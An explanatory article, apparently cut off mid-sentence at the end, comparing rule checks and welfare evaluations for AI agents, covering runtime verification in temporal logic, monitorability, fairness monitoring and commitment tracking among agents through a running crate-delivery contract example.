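# Checking whether AI agents keep rules and checking whether they make others better off

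## What is a rule check, and what is a welfare evaluation?

A rule check establishes whether someone's conduct followed a stated rule, such as a delivery deadline. A welfare evaluation establishes whether that conduct left the people it affected better or worse off. Auditors and courts have long done rule checks, and economists who assess public policy do welfare evaluations. Computer scientists now apply both to AI agents, which are programs that buy, book or negotiate for a person or a firm. Many of these agents are built on large language models. The two assessments can differ because an agent can follow every rule and still leave its customer poorer.

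Rule checks and welfare evaluations are both relevant to agents that deal with one another. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) proposed a research field to help humans and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare, which is a standard about outcomes. They thought cooperation requires several capabilities, including commitment, meaning some way to overcome each side's incentive to renege on an arrangement. A rule check can test whether an agent reneged. In one of their examples, a car wants to cross several lanes of busy traffic, and another driver will make room only if the first commits to moving along and not staying in the lane. An onlooker can see whether the first car moved along, but it is harder to tell whether both drivers, and the ones queuing behind them, were better off. Dafoe and colleagues treat commitment as a means to joint welfare,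 and they warn that agents can also use cooperative skill to exclude others. A price-fixing cartel whose members all keep their word is a familiar case.

### Traces, monitors and verdicts

For example, a simple contract requires a customer to pay 100 at the start and a supplier to deliver ten crates by the end of week 3. Filling the order costs the supplier 60. The customer pays, and the ten crates arrive on time.

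Checking this contract by machine requires a trace, the recorded sequence of observable events and actions in one run of a system. *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, by Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, counts any observation about the system as an event. *AgentLTL* (2026) uses a more specific format for language-model agents that act by calling software tools, in which each entry holds the tool's name, the call's arguments, its result and its position in the sequence. A trace for the crate contract might contain two such entries, a payment call with the amount 100 and a delivery call with the quantity ten.

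Positions give the order of the calls but not the time between them, so they are not enough to check a deadline. Some rule languages have clocks or time intervals for this purpose. For the crates, a simpler method is enough, because the end of each week can be recorded as a separate event.

A rule then divides all possible traces into those that keep it and those that break it. The crate rule admits the traces in which, once the customer has paid, week 3 does not end until ten crates have arrived. Linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for rules about order in time, expresses this as

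paid → (¬end3 U delivered)

where the arrow stands for "if … then", ¬ for "not" and U for "until".

Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, define a monitor as a device that takes in a finite trace and returns a verdict. They argue that two verdicts are too few. Before the crates arrive nobody has broken the rule, yet it would mislead to report it as true when the next event may be a violation. Their monitor therefore returns "true" if every possible continuation of the trace satisfies the rule, "false" if none does, and "inconclusive" otherwise. On the crate contract the verdict is inconclusive after the payment and stays so at the end of week 1. It becomes true when the tenth crate arrives, and nothing later can change it. Had week 3 ended first, the verdict would have been false, equally for good, even with the van an hour away. (Some rules never get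 a final verdict from any finite trace; this one always has its verdict by the end of week 3.)

Language models produce text, but a formula contains symbols such as "delivered", so checking a model's output against a formula takes an extra step. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) uses a labelling function to turn the inputs and outputs so far into the set of statements that are true at that point, and the monitor works on those statements. One of the paper's example rules is that whoever receives a valid invoice must eventually pay it. To check that rule, a message such as "the transfer went out this morning" must first be turned into the statement "paid".

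The monitor needs no knowledge of the agent's inner workings, because it examines only the run that took place. Leucker and Schallhart contrast it with model checking, which examines every possible run of a system and so requires a model of it.

### What the customer and the supplier gained

The monitor's verdict on the crates is that the supplier kept the rule. Whether the customer gained depends on how much ten crates are worth to that customer, which the trace does not record.

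Utility is a number for how well an outcome serves a party by that party's own preferences. Here we measure it in money. The customer's utility is the value of the crates minus the price, and the supplier's is the price minus the cost. If they don't trade, both utilities are zero. A baseline is the alternative course of events that we compare with the actual one, and a party's gain is its utility in the actual outcome minus its utility in the baseline. The welfare sum is the total of all parties' utilities. A Pareto improvement is a change from the baseline that makes someone better off and nobody worse off.

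If the crates are worth 130 to the customer, then compared with no trade the customer gains 130 − 100 = 30 and the supplier gains 100 − 60 = 40. If the crates are worth only 80 and every entry in the trace stays the same, the customer loses 20. The supplier still gains 40, so the welfare sum still rises by 20. Now suppose the crates are worth 130 again, but a rival would have sold them to the customer for 90. The customer would have gained 40 by buying from the rival, so the actual deal leaves the customer 10 worse off than under that baseline.

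| Value to customer | Baseline | Verdict on the rule | Customer's gain | Supplier's gain | Change in the two parties' sum | Pareto improvement for the two? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | No trade | Satisfied | +30 | +40 | +70 | Yes |
| 80 | No trade | Satisfied | −20 | +40 | +20 | No |
| 130 | Rival sells at 90 | Satisfied | −10 | +40 | +30 | No |

The top two rows have the same trace, verdict and baseline, but differ on whether the trade was a Pareto improvement. A procedure that uses only the trace must give both rows the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong, and a better monitor would not fix this.

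The customer's signature shows that they valued the crates at 100 or more only if they could judge what the deal was worth. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) give some reason to doubt that language models can do this in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*. They had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiate supply contracts with one another in 162 runs, of which 159 ended in agreement. About 15 per cent of the contracts were not mutually beneficial in expectation. Most of these came from environments where prices, spoilage and delivery losses varied a great deal.

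The welfare sum and the Pareto standard give different results in the middle row. The sum subtracts the 20 lost from the 40 gained, which makes sense only if a unit of money matters equally to both parties. Friedman discusses Alfred Marshall's version of this reasoning in *The Need for Interpersonal Utility in Economics*. Marshall counted a change as an economic improvement if its total money value was positive. He considered this an imperfect proxy for utility, arguing that differences between people would usually average out when a change affected many of them. They can't average out with only one customer and one supplier. The Pareto standard doesn't require comparing utility between people, but it gives no ranking when one party gains and another loses.

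Another way to combine utilities is the maximin criterion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* describes as giving absolute priority to the worst-off. If the customer and the supplier started equally well off, the trade at a value of 80 raises the sum of their utilities but is worse than no trade under maximin, because the customer ends 20 below where both began.

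The result also depends on which parties are included. The bottom row leaves out the rival, who lost a sale. If the rival's cost would also have been 60, the rival is 30 worse off, and the sum over all three parties is unchanged.

Pareto efficiency, unlike Pareto improvement, does not depend on a baseline. An outcome is efficient if no feasible alternative would make someone better off and nobody worse off, so judging efficiency requires knowing what else the parties could have done. Suppose the only alternatives to the crate deal are the same deal at another price and no deal. Then the outcome in the middle row is efficient even though the customer lost 20, because every change that helps the customer hurts the supplier. The outcome in the top row, where both gained, is also efficient under these alternatives, but not if plainer packing could have saved the supplier 5 without making the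 customer worse off.

### What each evaluation takes as input

A rule check requires a rule and a trace. Determining who gained or lost requires the actual outcome, a baseline and each party's preferences. Calculating a welfare sum also requires a common scale. Judging efficiency requires the preferences and the set of feasible alternatives.

Sajja and colleagues built a simulator, ContractSim, that contains all of these and is close to a full-size version of the crate contract. In its main setting, a customer and a caterer negotiate in ordinary language over prices, deliveries and payments, then carry out the agreement over eleven weeks. A language model translates the final text into a constraint that assigns 1 to a course of events that keeps the contract and 0 to one that breaks it. The customer's utility is its budget minus what it paid, plus its private value for every dish delivered.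 The caterer's utility is the payments it received minus what it spent on ingredients. The baseline for mutual benefit is disagreement, in which case both sides keep their starting capital. To assess efficiency, the researchers searched the possible contracts for the Pareto frontier, the set of contracts under which neither side could do better without the other doing worse.

The designers could compute the utilities because they had written the customer's values and the supplier's circumstances into the simulation. The players have much less information. Both see the contract, the payments and the delivered products, which is enough to tell whether deliveries and payments followed the schedule. But only the supplier sees its stock, current ingredient prices and spoilage, and only the customer knows its own valuations. An outside evaluator of real agents would normally be closer to the players'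 position than to the designers'.

### Are rules easier to check than outcomes?

The claim that rules are easier to check than outcomes rests on separate premises about observation, specification and causation, and a given rule may meet one of them and fail another. Alamdari and colleagues lean towards this claim when they endorse earlier calls for audits to use explicit, verifiable criteria instead of vague assessments of whether a system is "fair" or "safe".

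The premise about observation is that everything a rule refers to is on record, while welfare depends on facts that are not. It holds for the crate deadline only because somebody decided to log the right events. Bartocci and colleagues treat the choice of events as part of writing the specification. If the log records the van's arrival but not the number of crates, no monitor can check the contract. If it records the number but not the condition of the goods, ten crates of spoiled fruit will pass the check. Some facts about welfare can also go on record. If a supplier logs its costs and receipts, a monitor can check its profit as well as its punctuality. Preferences are harder to record. Dafoe and colleagues take the fundamental preferences of agents as given, which is a sensible way to limit a research field, but an evaluator still has to find out what those preferences are.

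A rule written in formal logic can be precise enough for any two checkers to reach the same verdict, which is harder to achieve with "better off", but people seldom write contracts that way. "Deliver" might mean handing the crates to a carrier or getting them to the customer's door, and each meaning gives a different rule. Contracts also tend to include penalties, and Leucker and Schallhart point out that a party who violates a term and then pays the agreed penalty has not broken the contract. With a late-delivery clause, a supplier could miss week 3, refund 10 and remain within the agreement, so the verdict depends on whether the monitor has the clause as well as the deadline. Terms may also be incomplete, either because they leave several courses of action open or because events make them impossible to meet. Sajja and colleagues found no errors when they checked the translation of their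 agents' final agreements by hand, but they had required the agents to state the core terms explicitly. Welfare comparisons can be just as exact once someone has fixed the utilities and the way to combine them. The sums for the crates took one line each, but it was hard to know whether to write 130 or 80.

The last premise is that a rule check concerns only what happened, while a welfare evaluation also requires what would have happened otherwise. This seems the firmest of the three premises, but it doesn't hold for the many ordinary rules that contain causal words. Dafoe and colleagues ask whether a population of drivers has joint policies that would be Pareto improvements on the typical results of uncoordinated driving. Once the drivers coordinate, nobody can observe the uncoordinated traffic, so an evaluator has to estimate that baseline. The crate deadline requires no such estimate, because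 crates that arrive in week 2 are on time whatever the reason. But suppose the contract said that the supplier must not cause a delay, and a flood closed the road in week 3. The monitor would then have to establish whether the crates would have arrived on time had the supplier acted differently. The trace doesn't contain that information, just as it doesn't contain the rival's price.

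## Which rules can be decided from a finite record?

A log can record every event so far that a rule refers to and still be too short to settle whether an agent kept the rule. By the end of week 3, we can tell whether the crate deadline was met. But as long as the supplier stays in business, we can't tell whether it has kept a promise to answer every complaint "in due course", because it may still answer an old complaint or receive a new one. Linear temporal logic lets us distinguish these kinds of rule by their form.

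LTL treats a trace as a sequence of states, where each state is the set of basic statements true at that position. Besides "not", "and", "or" and "if … then", it has operators for time:

- ○p ("next") holds at a position if p holds at the following one.
- ◇p ("eventually") holds if p holds there or at some later position.
- □p ("always") holds if p holds there and at every later position.
- p U q ("until") holds if q holds there or later, and p holds at every position before that.

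Linear temporal logic (LTL) gives truth values to infinite traces, but a monitor has only the beginning of one, so it needs a third verdict, "undecided", for rules it can't yet judge kept or broken. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) treats "undecided" as a missing truth value rather than a third one. The whole run either keeps the rule or breaks it, but the part on record isn't yet enough to tell which.

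### Rewriting the rule week by week

A monitor can avoid storing the whole trace by replacing the formula after each state with a new one that the rest of the trace must satisfy. This technique is called progression. Basic statements become true or false according to the current state, and ○p becomes p. The formula p U q becomes "either q, or both p and p U q", where the standalone p and q are themselves rewritten for the current state.

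Suppose the log has one state per week and the customer pays in week 1. The deadline is then

paid → (delivered ∨ ○delivered ∨ ○○delivered)

where ∨ stands for "or". In week 1 "paid" becomes true, the first "delivered" becomes false, and each of the other two loses one ○. After simplification, "delivered ∨ ○delivered" remains.

| State logged | What the rest of the trace must satisfy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
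| None yet | paid → (delivered ∨ ○delivered ∨ ○○delivered) | Undecided |
| Week 1: payment, no crates | delivered ∨ ○delivered | Undecided |
| Week 2: no crates | delivered | Undecided |
| Week 3: ten crates arrive | true | Satisfied |
| Week 3, if no crates arrive | false | Violated |

Amjad and colleagues produced a machine-checked proof that progression gives the right verdict for every finite trace. The rewritten formula is equivalent to "true" exactly when the trace already guarantees that the rule will be kept, and to "false" exactly when the trace guarantees that it will be broken. Recognising these equivalences can be difficult. The formula "○delivered ∨ ○¬delivered" is true whatever happens, but a program that simplifies only one state at a time won't detect this until it has processed another state. A complete test can be slow, and formulas can grow exponentially in bad cases, so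 practical tools often use faster methods that may give a verdict late.

All this assumes that the monitor receives every relevant event, correctly labelled. This is harder to ensure when the events are spread across several agents or when a language model's text has to be labelled.

### Promises with and without a deadline

Now let the supplier trade indefinitely, under the rule that delivery eventually follows every payment:

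□(paid → ◇delivered)

If the supplier has not yet delivered the crates for a payment, it may still do so. If it has delivered for every payment so far, it may ignore the next one. Any finite log could therefore continue in a way that keeps the rule or in a way that breaks it. Amjad and colleagues make the same argument about computing systems that must eventually acknowledge every request, and conclude that no run-time monitor will ever be useful for checking this requirement.

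A three-week deadline changes this:

□(paid → (delivered ∨ ○delivered ∨ ○○delivered))

With the deadline, one payment followed by three weeks without crates, counting the week of payment, shows that the supplier broke the rule, and no later delivery can change that. No finite log can confirm that the supplier will always keep the rule, because it could miss the deadline on a later order.

Progression also reveals a flaw in this formula. Suppose the customer pays in weeks 1 and 2 and nothing arrives. The rest of the trace must then satisfy the standing rule, plus "delivered" for the older payment and "delivered ∨ ○delivered" for the newer one. A single delivery in week 3 meets both requirements, even if the customer has paid for twenty crates and received ten. The statements would need order numbers to prevent this.

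The rule with the deadline is a safety property, which means that any trace that breaks it does so at some finite point, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. A liveness property is one that no finite trace can refute, because every finite trace has some continuation that satisfies the property. A monitor can still confirm some liveness properties. For example, if the rule is that the crates in one order eventually arrive, a monitor can confirm it from the log on the day they come. The promise about every payment is also a liveness property, but a monitor can neither confirm nor refute it from a finite log.

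Alpern and Schneider showed in the 1980s that every property of infinite traces combines a safety property with a liveness property. The version of the crate rule with week-end events, ¬end3 U delivered, combines the safety property "week 3 does not end before delivery" with the liveness property "delivery happens eventually". If week 3 never ended and the crates never came, the supplier would break the rule, but no finite part of the log would prove it. The calendar excludes this case because week 3 always ends, but the formula does not state that assumption.

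The usual definition of a monitorable rule goes back to Pnueli and Zaks, who call a rule monitorable after a given finite trace if some finite continuation would settle whether the rule is kept or broken. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two readings, one requiring this after at least one finite trace and the other after every finite trace. Here "monitorable" has the stricter meaning, so a verdict must still be possible whatever has happened so far.

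*Towards Partial Monitoring* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2021) gives an example that shows why the difference between the readings matters. Adapted to crates, the customer first chooses either a single order, which the supplier must eventually deliver, or a standing order, under which deliveries must recur forever. One delivery settles the rule for a single order, but no finite record can settle it once the customer has chosen a standing order. A record that begins with that choice is called an "ugly" prefix, and because it is possible, the rule is monitorable only on the weak reading. Ferrando and Cardoso think a monitor for the rule is still worth having, provided it detects when it can no longer reach a verdict and shuts down to free memory.

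Other authors use stricter definitions. Aceto and colleagues consider the rule that failure never occurs and success eventually does. For the crates, this could mean that none ever spoils and that they eventually arrive. A crate can always spoil, so any trace so far can continue into a violation, which makes the rule monitorable in the Pnueli-Zaks sense. It is not monitorable under definitions that require a monitor to catch every violation, because the supplier could keep the crates fresh in its warehouse forever, and no finite trace would reveal that violation. Aceto and colleagues propose a scale of guarantees instead of a single definition. The weakest guarantee is that the monitor never reports a wrong verdict. Every rule has such a monitor, because one that never reports anything meets this guarantee.

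### Closing the log

Many real processes end, so the assumption of an infinite future is wrong for them. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) studies business processes in which every case eventually closes. It uses a version of LTL for finite traces and divides "undecided" into two verdicts. If the log stopped now, a temporarily satisfied rule would count as kept and a temporarily violated rule would count as broken. Satisfaction and violation are permanent when no continuation can change them.

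The supplier's open-ended promise to deliver is temporarily violated when the customer pays and temporarily satisfied again when the crates arrive. When the log closes, the current verdict becomes final, so even a rule that could not be decided earlier is decided then. De Giacomo and colleagues also let one rule depend on the verdict for another. For example, a refund could become due only once the violation of the delivery deadline is permanent.

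At the end of a log, "next" may refer to a state that doesn't exist. If the customer pays in week 1 and the log closes after week 2 with no crates, there is no third week in which to evaluate ○○delivered. The finite-trace logic has a strong "next" that requires another state to exist, so under it the supplier has broken the deadline. It also has a weak "next" without that requirement, which would count the deadline as kept. Whoever writes the rule must therefore choose which party bears the risk of the log closing early.

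When an auditor stops reading a log, the activity it records may still be going on. Amjad and colleagues give the example of a light that flashes on and off, under the rule that it must be on infinitely often. The provisional verdict depends only on whether the light was on at the last observation. The same problem arises with a customer who pays every Monday and receives crates every Friday. If the log ends on a Wednesday, the supplier is judged in violation, and if it ends on a Saturday, it is not, although its conduct is the same. A final verdict makes sense if the contract has expired, but not if the log ends while the contract is still running.

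### Rules that compare several runs

Suppose the contract also requires the supplier to treat any two customers with the same order alike, and each trace records how one order was handled. A single trace cannot show that the supplier broke this rule, because a supplier that handled every such order in that way would be keeping it. Two traces are enough if, for example, two customers order ten crates each and one receives them in week 1 and the other in week 3. The supplier has then broken the rule, even though both deliveries met the deadline.

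A rule of this kind is a hyperproperty, which means it classifies sets of traces, whereas an ordinary LTL rule classifies traces one at a time. An extension of LTL called HyperLTL can express it by quantifying over traces: for all traces π and π′ with the same order, □(delivered in π ↔ delivered in π′), where ↔ means "exactly when". Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues (2019) explain in *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties* that a monitor may find violations of such a rule but can never confirm that the rule holds, because it cannot establish that it has observed every trace the system could produce.

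"Same order" is also ambiguous. The supplier may have had full shelves one week and empty ones the other, and the rule has to specify whether that matters. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2025) works with a single long log of decisions and measures how close inputs are instead of requiring them to be identical. For each new decision, its monitor returns all earlier ones with close inputs but outputs that were not close. If it never returns any, the supplier treated similar customers on the log similarly. The contract requires more than this, because "would" also covers orders that nobody placed.

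Some rules that compare traces can never be decided from a finite record. One example is the rule that for every order the supplier refuses, it would refuse the same order from some customer in another region. A refusal without a match doesn't show that the supplier broke the rule, since the match may be in a trace that nobody observed, and a refusal with a match doesn't show that the next one will have a match too. Stucki and colleagues studied rules of the form "for every trace there is a trace such that F holds at every position", where F compares the current states of the two traces. They proved that such a rule is non-monitorable exactly when some state fails F when compared with itself and every state has at least one possible partner that satisfies F with it. The regional rule meets both conditions, because an order cannot come from a different region than itself and a matching order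 from another region is always possible.

A model of the system can overcome this limit. In what Stucki and colleagues call gray-box monitoring, the monitor considers only the continuations that the model allows. If the supplier's dispatch program puts orders from distant postcodes in a slower queue, its code and one observed local order are enough to refute equal treatment, without a second customer's order. Stucki and colleagues applied the method to a privacy rule under which a program may collect only data that it uses. Their monitor gathered candidate inputs while the program ran and passed them to an automated prover that analysed the code. When the analysis was too coarse, the result was inconclusive. A model that omits something the program can do is more dangerous, because it may lead to a false verdict of "satisfied".

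Software can sometimes be run again even if its code is secret. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025) describes a parallel form of monitoring in which a fixed number of traces arrive side by side, for instance from copies of a system that received different secret inputs. An auditor could send the same order to two copies of an automated supplier, changing only the customer's address. In *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces*, Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa (2025) give the monitor functions that build additional traces while it runs. This allows sound monitoring of some rules that combine "for every" and "there is". For a rule about what a supplier would have done, however, a constructed trace is only as reliable as the function that builds it. If the supplier is human, the auditor has no code to read and cannot rerun the week, so the problem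 of the flooded road remains.

### Rates, averages and error bounds

One late delivery may be due to a flat tyre, but with hundreds of orders on record, an auditor can compare on-time rates. *Algorithmic Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2025) treats each decision as the toss of a coin whose bias may change over time. The average of the recorded outcomes is exact and requires no assumptions. If R is the on-time rate after t − 1 orders and x is 1 for an on-time delivery and 0 for a late one, the new rate is (x + (t − 1)R)/t.

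By contrast, no monitor can reliably estimate the long-run rate if every pattern of change is possible. Cano and colleagues show this with an example of two suppliers. One delivers its first k orders late and every later order on time, while the other is always late. If the logs cover no more than k orders, they are identical, but the suppliers' long-run rates of on-time delivery are 1 and 0.

Suppose instead that every order has the same unknown chance p of arriving on time. After t orders, p lies within

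ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2t)

of the recorded rate with probability at least 1 − δ. This guarantee is pointwise, because it holds at each moment taken separately. Over an endless run, a pointwise monitor will almost surely be wrong at least once. A uniform guarantee gives a probability of at least 1 − δ that the interval is right at all times together, and an auditor who intends to act as soon as the interval looks bad needs this stronger kind. It costs wider intervals, as the formulas in *Algorithmic Fairness* show for δ = 0.05:

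| Orders observed | Pointwise error | Uniform error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±0.14 | ±0.28 |
| 1,000 | ±0.04 | ±0.09 |
| 10,000 | ±0.01 | ±0.03 |

Researchers have used such estimates to monitor group fairness. One measure is demographic parity, the difference between two groups' chances of a favourable decision. Suppose 90 of 100 local orders and 70 of 100 distant ones arrive on time, a recorded gap of 0.20. Using the pointwise bound for each group, the underlying gap lies between −0.07 and 0.47 with at least 90 per cent confidence, so equal treatment is still possible. With the same rates over 1,000 orders per group, the range is 0.11 to 0.29, which excludes zero.

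Successive orders are seldom independent. In *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) unify monitors from their earlier papers. These monitors allow for dependence by modelling the system as a Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state. The monitor does not need the chain's probabilities. If part of the state is hidden, such as an applicant's credit score, the monitor must assume that the chain has settled into its long-run pattern, which Henzinger and colleagues consider reasonable for systems that have been running for a long time. It also needs a bound on the mixing time, roughly the number of steps until the starting state stops mattering. For a simple rate, the pointwise error is multiplied by three times the square root of that bound. A bound of 4 makes the interval six times as wide,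 and it takes 36 times as many observations to restore the original width.

A wrong assumption can produce a confident but wrong verdict. Cano and colleagues describe a process that uses two coins, one landing heads 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, and rarely switches between them. In the long run heads and tails balance. After a long stretch of one coin, a monitor that assumes there is only one will report that the process is biased, with a narrow interval around 0.9 or 0.1 for the probability of heads. More data from the same stretch makes the interval narrower still.

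It also matters whether fairness is a property of the process or of the run that took place. Henzinger and colleagues imagine choosing one of those two coins at random at the start and tossing it forever. The process is fair on average over all possible runs, but every actual run is heavily biased one way or the other. They therefore define fairness by the long-run frequencies of the actual run. A supplier that tossed a coin on its first day to decide which region to neglect would be fair on average, but it would still neglect one region throughout the actual run.

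Rates can also drift, sometimes because of the decisions themselves. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (2023) addresses fairness measures that vary over time. Cano and colleagues survey a method for cases in which each outcome shifts the next probability. The monitor needs the size of the shifts but not the initial probability.

These methods can measure some facts about welfare if someone records them. Henzinger and colleagues monitor what they call the social burden of a college's admission threshold, which is the average amount qualified students spend to reach it, for example on private tuition. The monitor can calculate this average because the spending is recorded. Another measure, equal opportunity, compares different groups' chances of getting a loan among applicants who would repay it. Cano and colleagues note that the classical setting assumes repayment behaviour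 is observed whatever the bank decides. In practice, an applicant whom the bank turns down has no loan to repay, so the log does not show whether that applicant would have repaid.

The customer's gain from the crates is even harder to determine. Ten thousand orders would be enough to estimate the on-time rate to within about 0.01, if the chance of on-time delivery stayed constant. But, as with the single trade, the record would look the same whether the crates were worth 130 or 80 to the customer, and more orders of the same kind would not help. Customers could report their valuations after each delivery, and a monitor could average these reports as easily as it averages late deliveries. The accuracy of that average would depend on how candid the customers were, and it would still not account for a rival who might have sold the crates for 90.

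## How are commitments and norms monitored among several agents?

So far, a single log has held every event in the crate contract. With several agents, the customer's bank may record the payment while a carrier records the delivery, and there might be no party that has both records. A checker then has to work out who owes what to whom and who will report the relevant events.

Researchers who study multi-agent systems describe much of what agents owe one another as commitments. A commitment has a debtor who makes a promise, a creditor who receives it, a condition and a promised result. For the crates, this is

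C(supplier, customer, paid 100, ten crates by the end of week 3)

The customer's duty to pay is a separate commitment, with the customer as debtor.

Munindar Singh helped to establish this approach in the 1990s. *Tosca* (King, Günay and colleagues, 2017), which he co-wrote, derives the state of each commitment from the messages that agents send. In the paper's example, a merchant's quote creates a commitment to deliver. Payment within ten time units of the quote "detaches" the commitment, meaning the merchant now owes the goods unconditionally. Shipment within five time units of payment discharges it. The commitment expires if the customer doesn't pay in time, and the merchant violates it if the goods don't ship in time after payment. Many accounts of commitments also let the debtor (here, the merchant) cancel a commitment and the creditor (the customer) release the debtor from it.

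| State | What puts the crate commitment in this state | What the monitor must receive |
|---|---|---|
| Created | The supplier offers ten crates for 100 | The offer and its order number |
| Expired | The payment date passes without payment | The date and a complete record of payments |
| Detached | The customer pays 100 | The payment, its date and its order number |
| Discharged | Ten crates arrive by the end of week 3 | The delivery, its quantity, date and order number |
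| Violated | Week 3 ends without ten crates, although the customer has paid | The date and a complete record of deliveries |
| Cancelled | The supplier withdraws | The supplier's notice |
| Released | The customer gives up the claim | The customer's notice |

Monitoring tools often compute these states with the event calculus, a logic in which an event can make a fact true, and the fact stays true until another event makes it false. Payment makes "delivery is due" true, and delivery or release makes it false. If it is still true when week 3 ends, the supplier has violated the commitment.

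Expiry and violation both depend on something not happening, so the monitor needs a complete record. If the carrier forgets to report a delivery, the log looks the same as if the crates never came. A lost release notice also leads to a false accusation, because the monitor will still count the delivery as owed. The contract has to specify whether a supplier that cancels after payment has broken its promise or was allowed to withdraw.

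### When the parties' records differ

Without a shared log, each party works out the state of a commitment from the messages it has sent and received. King and colleagues call a commitment aligned if the debtor can infer from its messages every duty that the creditor can infer from its own. The debtor may also know of duties that the creditor doesn't. For example, if a supplier (the debtor) has sent an offer that the customer (the creditor) hasn't yet received, only the supplier knows of the commitment. The commitment is still aligned, because the customer doesn't expect anything the supplier is unaware of.

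Some differences between the agents' records disappear on their own. When the customer sends a payment, the customer's record shows that delivery is due, and the supplier's record shows the same once the payment arrives. Other differences are permanent. In one of King and colleagues' examples, a separate shipper delivers the goods directly to the customer. If they come late, the customer can infer a violation, but the merchant has no record of when they arrived. In another, the customer pays an escrow service, which holds the money until delivery, so the merchant doesn't know that the time for delivery has started.

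*Tosca* generates the missing messages automatically. Given the commitments and the original messages, it produces a protocol in which, for example, the customer forwards notice of the escrow payment to the merchant. King and colleagues designed it to guarantee progress towards alignment without introducing deadlocks or inconsistent messages. Alignment means the parties have compatible records, but those records could still be wrong. If the shipper reports a delivery that never took place and both sides rely on the report, they will agree that the supplier kept its promise.

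### Observers and monitors

Agents are also subject to norms, which may come from a law or a platform's terms of use and needn't be promises to a particular creditor. *A Framework for Monitoring Agent-Based Normative Systems* (Modgil, Faci and colleagues, 2009) proposes an architecture that separates observing what agents do from judging it. Observers send monitors reports of what happened. Each monitor combines the reports with a transition network for a norm, a diagram of states connected by labelled arrows. It follows the arrows to determine whether an agent has fulfilled or violated the norm. Modgil and colleagues built a proof of concept for electronic contracts.

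For the crates, one observer could sit at the bank and another at the customer's loading dock. When the bank observer reports a payment, the network moves from "no duty yet" to "delivery due". It then moves to "fulfilled" if the dock observer reports ten crates, or to "violated" if a report that week 3 has ended arrives first. This arrangement depends on trusted observers, since the monitor has no other source of information about what happened at the dock.

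### Runs that look the same to a monitor

Even honest observers may report too little. In *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout (2013) show how to analyse what a monitor with limited information can establish. They treat a norm as a set of acceptable runs, and a monitor as a function m that maps each actual run r to the set m(r) of all runs that r might be, given the monitor's observations.

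Suppose the contract requires ten sound crates and the dock observer counts crates without opening them. If ten arrive on time, m(r) contains a run in which the goods are sound and another in which they have spoiled. Bulling and colleagues distinguish three results:

- The monitor detects a violation if every run in m(r) breaks the norm.
- It detects compliance if every run in m(r) keeps the norm.
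- It returns "indifference" if some runs in m(r) keep the norm and others break it.

The dock monitor returns "indifference" for the ten crates because nobody examined the goods, so their condition will stay unknown however long the monitor waits. It returns "undecided" when a crate's deadline has not yet passed, since whether the deadline was met will be known later.

A monitor is sound for a norm if every violation it detects is real, and complete if it detects every violation. Bulling and colleagues call a monitor with both properties sufficient. Any monitor whose set m(r) always includes the actual run is sound, because if every run in the set breaks the norm, the actual one does too. The dock monitor is sound for this reason, but it is not complete, since it misses spoiled goods. If a noisy camera records events that never happened, m(r) may exclude the actual run, and the monitor may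 report a violation by an agent that broke no norm.

Several weak monitors can be sufficient together. Combining them leaves only the runs consistent with every monitor's observations, which is the intersection of their sets of possible runs. In an example adapted from Bulling and colleagues, a supplier must answer a complaint with either a replacement or a refund, but not both. The warehouse records replacements and the bank records refunds. A warehouse record of a replacement doesn't show whether the supplier kept the rule, because the supplier may also have paid a refund. The bank record has the same weakness, but together the two records identify which of the four possible runs took place. A monitor that reports only whether both remedies occurred would be insufficient, because it can't distinguish a supplier that did nothing from one that gave a single remedy.

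Designers can check in advance whether a set of monitors is sufficient, but they need a model of all the runs the system could produce. Bulling and colleagues proved that this problem is PSPACE-complete, like LTL model checking, and known algorithms for such problems can take exponential time in the worst case. In the crate example, the monitors are clearly insufficient if none of them examines the goods, because combining their reports won't distinguish sound crates from spoiled ones.

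### Replacing a norm with one that can be checked

The customer could hire an inspector, but that might cost more than the crates are worth. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014), in *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, take the monitor as fixed and change the norm instead. They write a conditional obligation as (c, O(φ), d). Once condition c holds, the agent must bring about φ no later than the deadline d. The ideal norm for the crates is

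(paid, O(ten sound crates), end of week 3)

In their framework, a monitor can ask a fixed set of yes-or-no questions about each state. It can't distinguish two states that give the same answers, or two runs whose states match in this way at every step. The method replaces each part of the norm with something these questions can settle. For any statement φ there are two candidates:

- φ⁻ is the broadest checkable statement that guarantees φ.
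- φ⁺ is the narrowest checkable statement that φ guarantees.

If φ is "ten sound crates", then φ⁺ is "ten crates". Nothing the dock monitor can check guarantees the goods are sound, so φ⁻ is "false", a statement that never holds.

Alechina and colleagues replace the obligation with (c⁻, O(φ⁺), d⁻). An agent violates the new norm only if the duty certainly arose, the deadline certainly passed, and the agent certainly failed to do what was required. For the same reason, a prohibition (c, P(φ), d), which forbids φ from the time c holds until d, becomes (c⁻, P(φ⁻), d⁺). The crate monitor can check the payment and the date, so only the middle part of the obligation changes, and the supplier now has to deliver ten crates, whatever their condition.

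This approximation is optimal in a specific sense. Every violation of the new norm is also a violation of the ideal one, so the monitor never accuses anyone unfairly. Among all the checkable norms with this property, none detects a violation that the optimal one misses. The result also depends on known facts that connect what the monitor can check with what the norm requires. Suppose that the dock has a thermometer and that crates which arrive warm are always spoiled. The best checkable norm is then "ten crates, none of them warm", which catches more violations:

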